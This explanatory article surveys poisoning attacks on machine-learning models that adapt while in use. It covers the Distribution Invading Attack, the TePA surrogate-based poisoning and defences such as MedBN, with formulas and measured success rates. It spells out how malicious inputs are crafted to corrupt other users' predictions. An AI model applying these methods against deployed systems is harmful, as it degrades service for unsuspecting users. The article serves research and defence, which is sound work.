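# Attacks on test-time adaptation and continual learning methods

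## Models that learn while in use, and how an attacker can reach them

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. To train the model, developers run examples through it, measure its errors with a formula called the loss, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights usually stay fixed after release, so using the model does not change how it treats later inputs.

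*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that update a model from the inputs it receives in use, changing anything from a few normalisation values to all of its weights. *Test-time adaptation* adjusts a trained model to the unlabelled inputs that people ask it to classify, so that it can cope with data unlike its training data. *Continual learning* trains one model on a sequence of tasks while trying to keep its skill at the earlier ones. Language models can also learn in use, through updates on a prompt, on supplied examples or on their own answers, which is called test-time training. With all of these methods, anyone who supplies the inputs or the training data can influence the model's weights, and so alter what it does for other people or what it does later.

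### Why a fixed model fails on unfamiliar data

A trained model is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data. A mismatch between the two is called *distribution shift*. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving system that was trained on clear daylight scenes and then encounters snow, fog and glare. A car in fog is still a car, but its pixels look different. The distribution of inputs, p(x), has changed, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), has not. This is called covariate shift, and test-time adaptation is a remedy for it, but it cannot correct some other shifts. The same paper describes road-surface features that indicate "safe" in dry weather and "unsafe" in wet weather, so the right answer changes while the distribution of inputs does not. No method that uses only unlabelled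 inputs could detect that change.

The standard way to measure the problem is to train a model on clean images and test it on damaged ones. This method comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Its ImageNet-C test set contains the validation images of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset, damaged by algorithm in 15 ways, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C does the same to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary 26-layer network misclassified 40.8% of the CIFAR-10-C images at the highest severity.

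These benchmarks measure average accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over naturally occurring corruptions, and contrast it with adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the worst small change someone could choose for that particular classifier. Adaptation methods became known for raising average accuracy, but a method can raise it a great deal while leaving worst-case accuracy unchanged or lowering it.

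### One round of test-time adaptation

Wang and colleagues introduced the standard method, TENT (short for "test entropy"). It processes inputs, such as foggy photographs, in batches. Their CIFAR experiments used batches of 128 images.

The first thing to change is the normalisation. Many image classifiers contain *batch normalisation* layers, a design by Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, which rescale the intermediate numbers, or activations, that pass through the network. For one activation x the layer computes

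y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that activation, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns in training. During training the layer computes μ and σ² from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy considered this dependence undesirable once the model was in use, so they had the finished network switch to fixed statistics from the training data. Its output then depends only on the input.

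Test-time adaptation instead computes μ and σ² afresh from each incoming batch. To see why this helps, suppose an activation has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four clean images, giving a mean of 5 and a variance of 5. Leaving out ε, γ and β, the third image normalises to (6 − 5)/√5, or about 0.45. If fog adds 10 to every value, the stored statistics turn the third image into (16 − 5)/√5, or about 4.9, far outside the range that later layers received in training. Statistics from the foggy batch, whose mean is 15, bring it back to 0.45. Real corruption is less uniform, but in the experiments of Wang and colleagues this step alone cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 40.8% to 17.3%. However, one person's inputs can now affect another person's predictions.

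With the new statistics in place, the network makes its predictions. For each image it gives a probability p_c for every class c, and TENT measures how undecided those probabilities are by their entropy:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Take three classes and natural logarithms. A confident prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.11. An unsure one of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 has an entropy of about 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 that three equal probabilities would give. The TENT loss, as Cong, He and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, write it out, is the average of this quantity over the B images in the batch:

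L = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_c p(c|x_i) log p(c|x_i)

The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the method needs no labels. *Entropy minimisation* pushes the model towards more confident predictions in the hope that they will also be more accurate. Wang and colleagues found support for this on corrupted images, where predictions with lower entropy were more often right and heavier corruption went with higher entropy. But this correlation can fail even without an attacker. When they adapted a classifier of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

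To lower the loss, TENT takes one gradient step on the scale and shift of each normalisation layer, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step:

γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂L/∂β

Wang and colleagues updated only the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and froze every other weight. The weights are the only remaining trace of the training data, so changing them all could pull the model away from what it had learned. They also optimised over whole batches, because on a single image the model can trivially reach zero entropy by putting all the probability on the class it already rates most likely.

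What an attacker can affect depends on when the model updates and whether it keeps the changes. By default, TENT predicts before its gradient step takes effect, so the recomputed statistics influence the current batch and the new scales and shifts influence the next one. Other methods update first and then predict. The operator then either restores the original weights or keeps the changed ones. In what Maharana and colleagues call continual test-time adaptation, the model starts from its released weights and carries each change into the next batch for as long as data arrive. Cong and colleagues note that one early method performs much better when it carries its updates forward than when it starts afresh for every image. However, carrying updates forward also means that a bad update can affect later batches.

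Adding the gradient steps further reduced the CIFAR-10-C error in the *Tent* experiments, from 17.3% to 14.3%. In that test, the network adapted to the test images before making the scored predictions. On ImageNet-C, where it predicted and adapted as the data came in, TENT had 44.0% error, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone.

Another common training signal is the *pseudo-label*, which is the model's own prediction treated as the correct answer. It can be a single class or a "soft" label that gives a probability for every class, as Wu, Jia and colleagues describe in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023). A wrong pseudo-label trains the model towards its own mistake, and such mistakes can compound over a long run without resets.

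### Learning one task after another

Continual learning is closer to ordinary training. The model receives labelled data for task A, then task B, then task C, and should end up able to do all three. The obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp loss of skill at earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, explain that training on task B changes the weights that task A depended on, because task B's loss gives no incentive to preserve them. They demonstrated this with handwritten digits, using the same images for every task but shuffling the pixels in a different fixed pattern each time, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. Under plain training, the error on the first task rose steeply as soon as training on the second began, and rose further with each added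 task.

One remedy is *replay*, which keeps some examples from the old tasks and mixes them into the training data for the new one. This works because training then fits the weights to all the tasks at once. Kirkpatrick and colleagues object that the store of examples has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) describes a version that avoids the store by training a second model to generate imitations of the old data. At task number τ, real data from the new task typically get a weight of 1/τ in the loss and the imitations get the rest, so at the fifth task the imitations get four-fifths of the weight.

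The other common remedy leaves old data out altogether and penalises changes to important weights. Its best-known form is *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed. While training on task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss for task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of task A. F_i estimates how much the weight mattered to task A; near the end of training it corresponds to how sharply task A's loss would rise if the weight moved. The constant λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. The inventors compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for the weights that matter more. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the penalty if its F_i is 10, but only 0.0125 if its F_i is 0.1. Training on task B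 therefore mostly changes weights that mattered little to task A.

The formula can be justified with Bayesian statistics. A probability distribution over the weights' possible values represents what is known about them from task A's data. This distribution is too complicated to compute exactly, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on θ*_i and narrower where F_i is large. Adding the logarithm of that curve to task B's objective produces the squared penalty.

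The penalty must vary from weight to weight. On the shuffled digits, an equal penalty on every weight protected task A but left too little freedom to learn task B, whereas EWC managed both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on shuffled and rotated digits that EWC forgets far less than plain training, and found that it learns new tasks slightly less well. Every setting of λ trades stability, the retention of old knowledge, against plasticity, the capacity to learn from new data, with larger values favoring stability.

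Neither remedy checks where the data came from. Replay retrains the model on whatever is in the store, and EWC limits changes to the weights that were important for the earlier data, regardless of what the model learned from them.

Test-time adaptation can also make a model forget. It works without labels, usually without old data to replay, and often with a single pass over each batch. Maharana and colleagues point out that the model risks losing the general competence its developers tested before release, rather than performance on an earlier task.

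### Where an attacker can intervene

NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks on machine learning largely by the stage at which they happen. *Evasion* belongs to the deployment stage, when the model is complete. The attacker takes an input x whose correct label is y and searches for a small change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y; θ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ b

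where b limits the size of the change, often so that a person would not notice it. The weights θ are a constant here. The model gives a wrong answer to the attacker's own input, and the next user's input passes through exactly the same model as before.

*Poisoning* happens during training. The attacker needs some control over the training set, and uses it to add altered or mislabelled examples. Training on these examples corrupts θ, which affects everyone who later uses the model.

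A model that learns in use does not fit the division, since its deployment is also a stage of training. Each batch B_t changes the weights:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇L(B_t; θ_t)

and B_t may hold the attacker's inputs alongside *benign inputs*, the unaltered ones that ordinary users send. *Test-time poisoning* means submitting crafted inputs to an adapting model so that its updates harm its later or simultaneous predictions. The attacker needs no more access than for evasion, yet the harm falls on other people. Attacks on continual learners need labelled data, but they exploit the same openness: the attacker contributes examples to a later task in order to damage an earlier one.

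Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard this is, and both sides make a valid point. Wu and colleagues stress the ease of access, since sending unlabelled inputs to a service is simpler than tampering with a training set. Cong and colleagues argue that success is harder to achieve than with conventional poisoning, where the poisoned data passes through the model many times during training and can affect every weight. An input at test time usually gets one pass, often affects only a small part of the model, and competes with benign inputs that pull the weights back.

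Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST defines a *white-box* attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, a *black-box* attacker as one who can send queries but otherwise knows little or nothing about it, and a *grey-box* attacker as one in between. These terms are harder to apply to an adapting model because its weights keep changing. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, point out that a white-box attacker would have to read the current weights off the provider's servers after every update. They consider it more realistic to assume a grey-box attacker who knows the architecture and the initial weights, as anyone would if the provider had started from a well-known open model. The label is loose, however, because they also apply it to the attack by Cong and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the adaptation method and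 roughly what the training data looked like, but not the architecture or any of the weights.

Without the current weights, an attacker cannot compute directly which change to an input would do the most harm. Against a fixed model, the attacker can instead send many slight variations of one input and infer the most harmful change from the responses. This method fails against an adapting model, because every query may change the model. The usual solution is a *surrogate model*, which the attacker uses as a stand-in for the target. The attacker crafts inputs on the surrogate, where every weight is visible, and relies on the fact that such inputs tend to work on other models too. Cong and colleagues train their surrogate on separate data without querying the target, whereas Su and colleagues keep adjusting theirs to match the target's answers.

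Some attackers aim to lower overall accuracy, while others want one particular input to receive a particular wrong label. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the *trigger*, such as a small square in the corner of an image. The model performs almost normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In a conventional backdoor attack, the attacker has to place the trigger in the training data, so that the model learns to associate it with the behaviour, and again in a later input to activate that behaviour.

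*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, so its meaning varies with that goal. In the kind of targeted attack that Wu and colleagues define, the attacker succeeds when a chosen image receives the chosen wrong label. Su and colleagues use the term for the error rate on benign inputs, which is above zero before any attack begins. If a model already misclassifies 15% of benign inputs, its attack success rate starts at 15%.

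## Malicious inputs that change predictions for others in the same batch

Research on attacks against test-time adaptation began in 2023, when Wu and colleagues published the Distribution Invading Attack. The attacker adds a few crafted images to a batch, which causes the model to misclassify another person's unaltered image in the same batch. Evasion attacks, by contrast, affect only the prediction for the altered image.

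### Two routes from one image to another

A malicious image can affect predictions for the other images in its batch through the recomputed batch statistics or through the weight update. Changing one image changes the statistics, which immediately shifts the normalised values that the next layer receives for all the others. Malicious images also contribute to the gradient used to update the scales and shifts. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the model updated before it predicted, so malicious images could affect predictions for the same batch in both ways.

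A single activation shows how much the statistics can move. Suppose a batch contains 190 benign images, on which the activation has mean 0 and variance 1, and 10 malicious images, on which its value is 10. The batch mean and variance are

μ = (190 · 0 + 10 · 10) / 200 = 0.5

σ² = (190 · 1 + 10 · 10²) / 200 − 0.5² = 5.70

so the standard deviation is about 2.39. Without the attack, a benign value of 1 would stay at 1 after normalisation. With it, the result is (1 − 0.5)/2.39, or about 0.21, and a benign value of −1 becomes about −0.63. By controlling 5% of the batch, the attacker has pushed all the benign values downwards and squeezed them to less than half their normal spread.

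Differentiating the normalisation formula shows how much influence one malicious value has. Let z be the normalised value of a benign input, z_m that of a malicious one, and n the number of inputs in the batch. Raising the malicious activation x_m changes z at the rate

∂z/∂x_m = −(1 + z · z_m) / (nσ)

Because of the n in the denominator, one input has little influence in a large batch. The attacker can compensate by submitting several inputs with extreme values. The effect also repeats from layer to layer. In these experiments, the CIFAR network had 28 layers of this kind and the ImageNet network had 53.

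### How the attacker finds the images

The attacker needs pixel values that produce a particular mistake. In the targeted version of the attack, the attacker picks a benign image x_tgt and a wrong label y′, and solves

minimise over X_mal: L(f(x_tgt; θ*(X_B)), y′)

X_mal stands for the malicious images and X_B for the full batch, including the benign ones. The loss L is low when the model gives the wrong label a high probability. θ*(X_B) is the model after it has adapted to the batch, and this is what makes the problem hard, because adaptation is a minimisation too. It chooses the adjustable weights θ_A, usually the scales and shifts, to lower its own loss on the same batch:

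θ*_A = argmin over θ_A of L_TTA(X_B; θ_A)

The attacker therefore has to solve a nested optimisation problem. Every change to a malicious pixel changes the solution of the inner problem, and the attacker has to account for this when choosing the next change.

Wu and colleagues removed the inner problem in two stages. Adaptation methods usually take a single gradient step per batch, so the inner solution reduces to θ_A − η ∂L_TTA/∂θ_A. With a learning rate η of 0.001, that step barely changes the weights, so the attacker can treat them as constant. The adapted model then depends on the batch only through μ and σ², which have explicit formulas that are easy to differentiate.

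The rest of the attack is an ordinary gradient search. At each of 500 steps, the attacker assembles the batch, recomputes the statistics and measures the loss on the target image. The attacker then changes each pixel in the malicious images by 1/255 of the brightness range, in whichever direction lowers that loss, and clips it to a valid value.

Putting the inner problem back made the search about ten times slower and usually changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. For TENT with 10 malicious ImageNet-C images, the attack succeeded in 98.4% of trials with the inner problem and 98.7% without it. Leaving out the inner problem also lets the attacker run the search without knowing which adaptation method the operator uses.

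The attack ignores the weight update as an approximation, so it exploits only the shared statistics. The update slightly protects the target because it changes the model in a way the attacker did not plan for. When Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.005, the attack's success rate against TENT with 5 malicious images fell from 75.7% to 52.0%, although it stayed at 100% with 20. This does not show that faster adaptation is safer, because the approximation gets worse as the steps get larger, and an attacker who simulated the update might regain the lost success.

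### How often the attack succeeded

The tests used CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, and ImageNet-C, all at the middle severity level and in batches of 200. The six adaptation methods were one that only recomputes statistics, TENT, and four that train on different kinds of pseudo-label. Each batch was one trial with a random target image and a random wrong label, which gave 750 trials for each CIFAR benchmark and 375 for ImageNet-C. The malicious images only had to have valid pixel values. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the six methods.

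| Benchmark | 5 malicious (2.5%) | 10 malicious (5%) | 20 malicious (10%) | 40 malicious (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | – | 23.2–25.9% | 45.7–55.5% | 82.9–92.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | – | 26.1–46.8% | 71.6–93.7% | 99.9–100% |
| ImageNet-C | 57.9–80.8% | 92.8–99.5% | 100% | – |

With control of 5% of the batch, the attacker nearly always succeeded on ImageNet-C but only about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Several differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap. The attacker can set 49 times as many pixels in an ImageNet-C picture, and its classifier has almost twice as many batch normalisation layers. The ImageNet model was also much less accurate. With recomputed statistics and no attack, it misclassified 47.8% of the benign images, compared with 10.7% on CIFAR-10-C. There is some direct evidence that accuracy matters, because the attack succeeded more often as the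 corruption became more severe. Against recomputed statistics on ImageNet-C, 5 malicious images succeeded in 48% of trials on brightened pictures, the easiest kind to classify, and in every trial on pictures with defocus blur.

The evidence on the number of batch normalisation layers is weaker. Wu and colleagues first expected networks with more of these layers to be easier to attack, and compared three networks on CIFAR-10-C, using recomputed statistics. With 40 malicious images, the results roughly fit that expectation. The attack succeeded 79% of the time against VGG-19, which has 16 such layers, and about 93% of the time against two networks with 25 and 28. With 10 malicious images, however, VGG-19 was the easiest to attack, at 42%. They then restricted the claim to attackers with enough malicious data. The three networks also differ in many other respects, so this comparison can't really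 settle whether the number of layers matters.

The attacker's share of the batch matters more than the number of malicious images. When that share was 10%, the success rate on CIFAR-10-C with recomputed statistics was 61% in batches of 10, where the attacker had a single image, and 55% in batches of 200. On ImageNet-C it was about 100% at every batch size. Smaller batches gave some protection on CIFAR-100-C, where the attack succeeded 75% of the time in batches of 10 and 94% in batches of 200. Small batches give limited protection at best, and an attacker needs to upload very few images to target them.

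An indiscriminate attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible by maximising the loss on all the benign images. With recomputed statistics, 40 malicious images raised the error on the remaining images from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, 20 malicious images raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%. TENT was only slightly more robust. Adaptation had improved accuracy by more than 5, 10 and 12 percentage points on the three benchmarks, but the attack reduced it by about 17, 24 and 31 points, so users would probably have been better off with a model that did not adapt.

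A targeted attack can also lower accuracy for the rest of the batch, and an operator might notice. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a stealthy version, which minimises

L(target image, wrong label) + ω · L(other benign images, correct labels)

A larger ω puts more weight on preserving the other predictions. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images and recomputed statistics, setting ω to 0.1 kept the accuracy loss on the other images to about 2%, while more than 75% of the targeted attacks still succeeded.

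The malicious images need not look suspicious. When the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255, which is almost invisible, 32 images were enough for nearly 100% success on ImageNet-C. In another test, Wu and colleagues drew artificial snow on clean photographs, placing the flakes at random but choosing their strength and direction by gradient search. They added 20 of these photographs to a batch of snowy pictures, where a person checking would expect to see snow. The attack succeeded in at least 60% of trials against every method.

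### What the attacker has to know

These figures depend on the attacker knowing the exact weights just before the batch arrives and being able to read every other image in it. Wu and colleagues suggest a malicious insider as an example. The indiscriminate and stealthy versions of the attack also use the correct labels of the benign images, although someone who can see the images could usually supply the labels. Su and colleagues later criticised such assumptions as unrealistic.

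Wu and colleagues also tested the attack without assuming that the attacker can see the benign images, using ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise. The attacker instead computed the attack using training images with similar noise. With 5 malicious images, success fell from 92% to 52% against TENT and from 92% to 64% against recomputed statistics. With 10 malicious images, the attacker without access to the benign images succeeded 92% of the time against TENT and 100% against recomputed statistics. Each setting was tested on only 25 batches, so a single batch changes the success rate by four percentage points.

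In a further test, the attacker did not know which batch would contain the target, so they submitted identical copies of one malicious image throughout the stream of inputs. Any batch would then contain enough copies on average. The success rate hardly fell with 5 copies per batch, and with 10 it was unchanged against either TENT or recomputed statistics. However, the attacker then has to supply 5% of all the traffic to the service, which is much harder than adding 10 images to one batch.

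In all these tests, the attacker still knew the model's current weights and the target image. An attacker without the weights would need a surrogate model, a case Wu and colleagues left to later work.

### Defences that limit the shared statistics

An operator could block this attack by reverting to the statistics stored in training, which no test input can change, but this would also remove the main benefit of adaptation. When Wu and colleagues ran the methods with stored statistics, accuracy fell by about 15 to 50 percentage points. They looked for defences that would keep most of the benefit.

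Wu and colleagues first tried starting from an adversarially trained model, which is one trained on images altered to cause errors. Such images also disturb the batch statistics during training, so the model should learn to tolerate the disturbance. On ImageNet-C with recomputed statistics, two adversarially trained models cut the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points when the attacker had 8 images. With 32 images, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. After adaptation, the two models were about as accurate on ImageNet-C as a standard model, but on CIFAR-100-C adversarially trained models remained less accurate.

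The next defence mixes the stored statistics (μ_s, σ_s²) with those of the test batch (μ_t, σ_t²):

μ = τμ_s + (1 − τ)μ_t and σ² = τσ_s² + (1 − τ)σ_t²

With τ = 0 the layer uses only the test batch, and with τ = 1 only the stored values. If the activation in the worked example has a stored mean of 0 and a stored variance of 1, τ = 0.6 gives a mixed mean of 0.2 and a mixed variance of 2.88. A benign value of 1 then normalises to 0.47, a partial recovery from 0.21 at τ = 0. But mixing also undoes some of the adaptation. In the earlier fog example, the stored mean was 5 and the foggy mean 15, so the same τ gives a mean of 9. The third image then normalises to about 3.1 instead of the correct 0.45.

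Raising τ reduced accuracy less on real corruptions than in this example. Accuracy was generally highest at around τ = 0.5 and dropped sharply only above 0.7. With τ at 0.6 and 20 malicious images, the attack's success rate against the adversarially trained ImageNet models fell to about 20%.

Wu and colleagues also compared each layer's statistics with and without the attack. The statistics barely changed in most layers but changed a great deal in the last few, especially layer 52 of 53. This suggested a defense that uses only stored statistics in the final layers and mixed ones elsewhere. It lowered the attack's success on ImageNet-C by about 50 percentage points for a standard model and 40 for the adversarially trained ones, with little loss of accuracy. With 40 malicious images instead of 20, the reduction for the standard model was only about 20 points. An operator would also have to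 choose τ and the number of protected layers before knowing what kind of unfamiliar data will arrive.

Some adaptation methods discard inputs that seem unreliable, but this is a poor defence against malicious ones. ETA, a refinement of TENT, updates the weights only on low-entropy inputs but still computes its batch statistics from every input. In tests by Wu and colleagues on ImageNet-C, attacks using 20 malicious images succeeded against ETA 99.5% of the time. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *MedBN* that malicious images tended to have low entropy, so a filter that removes uncertain inputs lets many of them through. On CIFAR-10-C, malicious images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards, both with ETA and with a second method that filters by confidence.

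### Replacing the mean with a median

Park and colleagues proposed replacing the mean in the normalisation formula with the median, because an attacker can move a mean arbitrarily far with one extreme value. The median depends on the order of the values, and they proved that it stays between the smallest and largest benign values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious, however extreme those are. In the worked example, if the benign values are normally distributed, the 10 malicious values move the median from 0 to about 0.07, compared with 0.5 for the mean.

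Their method, MedBN, uses the median η as the centre of each activation and then measures the spread around it:

η = median of the values x_i

ρ² = mean of (x_i − η)²

Replacing the mean with the median η needs no retraining and works with any adaptation method that recomputes batch statistics. But ρ², the measure of spread, is still a mean, so one extreme value can make it as large as the attacker wants, and the proof does not cover it. In the example, ρ is about 2.43, slightly more than the ordinary standard deviation. A benign value of 1 normalises to about 0.38, which is closer to the correct value than 0.21 but still far off. Park and colleagues also tried measuring the spread by the median distance from η.

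They tested all three at the highest severity, in batches of 200, with 40 malicious images for the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 for ImageNet-C. The table gives their results for recomputed statistics alone.

| Benchmark | Centre and spread | Error without attack | Targeted attack success | Error under indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary (means) | 14.9% | 83.9% | 31.0% |
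| CIFAR-10-C | MedBN | 15.2% | 19.2% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Both medians | 18.4% | 2.9% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Ordinary (means) | 40.1% | 91.8% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | MedBN | 40.8% | 2.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Both medians | 46.1% | 0.1% | 53.4% |
| ImageNet-C | Ordinary (means) | 66.6% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-C | MedBN | 69.6% | 0.4% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet-C | Both medians | 85.1% | 0.3% | 85.0% |

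MedBN lowers accuracy by between 0.3 and 3 percentage points when there is no attack, but it stops most targeted attacks. It performs better than its formula would suggest. Park and colleagues compared the statistics with and without malicious images and found that, in the deeper layers, both the centre and the spread moved less with MedBN than with ordinary batch normalisation. This is probably because a steadier centre in the early layers leaves less disturbance for later layers to amplify.

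The version with two medians is the most resistant to targeted attacks, but it loses too much accuracy to be attractive, especially on ImageNet-C. Part of that loss may come from a change of scale. For a normal distribution, the median distance from the median is only about two-thirds of the standard deviation. Park and colleagues' formula does not correct for this, so the later layers would receive larger values than they did in training.

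Besides MedBN, an existing method also worked as a defence in their comparison. It takes a running average of the statistics, starting from the stored ones and keeping 80% of the old value at each batch. Alone, it reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C to 18.2%, slightly lower than with MedBN, but the rate on ImageNet-C was still 11.0%. Combining it with MedBN reduced the rates to 8.7% and 0.3%. With the mixing defence of Wu and colleagues, they were 33.9% and 32.2%.

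MedBN protects less well as the share of malicious images grows. When 80 of 200 images were malicious, the targeted attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 38.3% of the time under MedBN, compared with 99.5% under ordinary normalisation. In batches of 16 with about a fifth of the images malicious, the success rate under MedBN was 29.1%. Park and colleagues also tested image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a street scene. With one malicious image in a batch of three, the attacker changed the label of a chosen pixel in another image 69.2% of the time under ordinary normalisation and never under MedBN.

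In the main experiments of Park and colleagues, the attacker knew about the defence and computed gradients through the median, so the defence's results did not depend on the attacker being unaware of it. They also tested what they call an adaptive attack, which adds a penalty to keep the median of the malicious values close to that of the benign ones. Against TENT with MedBN on CIFAR-10-C, the original attack succeeded 18.4% of the time and the adaptive one 7.5%. This is little evidence that MedBN resists adaptive attacks, because the penalty also weakened the attack against ordinary normalisation, where the success rate fell from 72.4% to 31.9%.

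The original attack is therefore the more demanding test, but it may also understate the danger. A median changes only when the middle value changes, so gradients give almost no information about how to move it, and another kind of search might do better. Park and colleagues also ran the attack for 100 steps, whereas Wu and colleagues had used 500. When Park and colleagues limited the attacker to the model's initial weights while the real model kept adapting, the success rate fell to 53.7% against ordinary normalisation and 11.2% against MedBN.

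### Models without batch normalisation

Group normalisation computes its mean and variance within each image rather than across the batch, and layer normalisation, common in language models, does the same within each input. One person's input therefore cannot shift another's normalised values, and can affect the other's prediction only through the weight update. Wu and colleagues note that, without batch normalisation, the attacker also cannot take the shortcut of dropping the inner optimisation problem.

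They tested one model of this type, a network with group normalisation that adapted on CIFAR-10-C. Its adaptation method, an early form of test-time training for images, has the model predict how far an image has been rotated and updates the weights based on its errors. This requires no labels because the system rotates the image itself, but it assumes that the image started upright. The attacker submitted ordinary images upside down. With 10, 20 and 40 of these in a group of 200, the error on benign images rose from about 14.5% to 18.8%, 21.0% and 25.4% respectively. The attacker needed only a rough idea of how the method learns, without access to gradients or knowledge of the weights.

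Park and colleagues provide a little more evidence on the weight update, though from models with batch normalisation. They compared an indiscriminate attack on one batch with an attack on every batch in turn, where damage to the weights can build up. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT's error was 28.1% when one batch was attacked and 35.7% when every batch was. They attribute the difference to accumulated damage. But the error for recomputed statistics alone also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%, and that method carries nothing from one batch to the next. Some other difference between the two experiments must account for that rise, so accumulation probably explains only about three of TENT's 7.6 points. They also left the inner problem out when designing their malicious images, so the result does not show what an attack aimed at the weights could achieve.

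An operator can block both routes by adapting to one image at a time and restoring the original weights after each prediction. Wu and colleagues left such methods out of their tests because each prediction is then independent of other users' inputs. They add that these methods are usually less accurate, since a single image gives much less information about the new conditions than a batch.

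## Poisoning an adapting model by queries alone

The Distribution Invading Attack needs the model's current weights and usually the other images in the batch. Cong and colleagues designed TePA, an attack that uses neither. The attacker submits images to the same service as everyone else, cannot even see the model's answers, and wants to lower accuracy for all later users. TePA targets models that carry their updates forward from one input to the next, because the harm has to build up in the model.

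The attacker knows the adaptation method and has data similar to the training data, but doesn't know how many inputs the model has already adapted to or when the poisoned images will reach it. Cong and colleagues consider it realistic that the attacker knows the method, because operators should publish their methods for security testing, as cryptographers do.

### Crafting inputs on a surrogate

With no feedback from the target, the attacker must finish the search in advance on a surrogate model. The targets were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two sizes of a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The surrogate was trained on 70,000 ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR size, none of which the targets had seen. For two of the adaptation methods, TENT and RPL, the surrogate was a VGG-11, a different and older design. For a third, TTT, it was a ResNet-18, so this is a less demanding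 test of whether the attack carries over to an unknown architecture.

The search starts from an ordinary image x and a loss L that depends on how the target adapts. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient on the surrogate, adds it to a running total g, and shifts every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of that total:

g ← g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

x ← x + α · sign(g)

Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, gives every step equal weight in the total. The attacker also limits the change in each pixel to 32/255 of the brightness range, four times the limit in the almost invisible version of the Distribution Invading Attack. The attack did less damage under tighter limits.

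An image tuned too closely to the surrogate may have no effect on the target, so the search randomly resizes the image before about half of its gradient computations. A change that still raises the loss at slightly different sizes probably depends less on the surrogate's exact weights. Measurements showed that the poisoned images raised the loss on the targets too. On a ResNet-18 using TTT, the adaptation loss was close to 0 for benign images and around 1.5 for poisoned ones.

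### A different poison for each way of adapting

*TTT* is the rotation method that Wu and colleagues attacked with upside-down photographs. Its network has shared early layers and two branches, one that classifies the object and one that predicts whether the image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. At test time, the method updates the shared layers and the rotation branch to lower the rotation loss, but leaves the classification branch fixed. The attacker searches for a single pattern of pixel changes that raises the rotation loss in all four orientations, cycling through them three times. Training on the resulting image distorts the shared layers, so the classification branch receives features it was not trained to interpret.

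*DUA* (dynamic unsupervised adaptation) has no loss at all. It keeps running values of the batch normalisation statistics and moves them a little towards each new image, which it first expands into 64 flipped, cropped and rotated copies. For the mean, the rule is

μ̂_t = (1 − m_t) · μ̂_{t−1} + m_t · μ_t, with m_t = 0.1 · 0.94^t + 0.005

where μ_t comes from the new image and m_t is its weight. The variance follows the same rule. Without a loss there is no gradient for the attacker to follow, and none is necessary. Cong and colleagues simply added random Gaussian noise to ordinary images, so this version of the attack needs no surrogate.

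TENT lowers the entropy of its predictions, so the attacker searches for images on which the surrogate's entropy is as high as possible. *RPL* (robust pseudo-labelling) updates the same scales and shifts as TENT but with a different loss. If p is the probability of the class that the model rates most likely, the loss for one image is

(1 − p^q) / q, with q = 0.8

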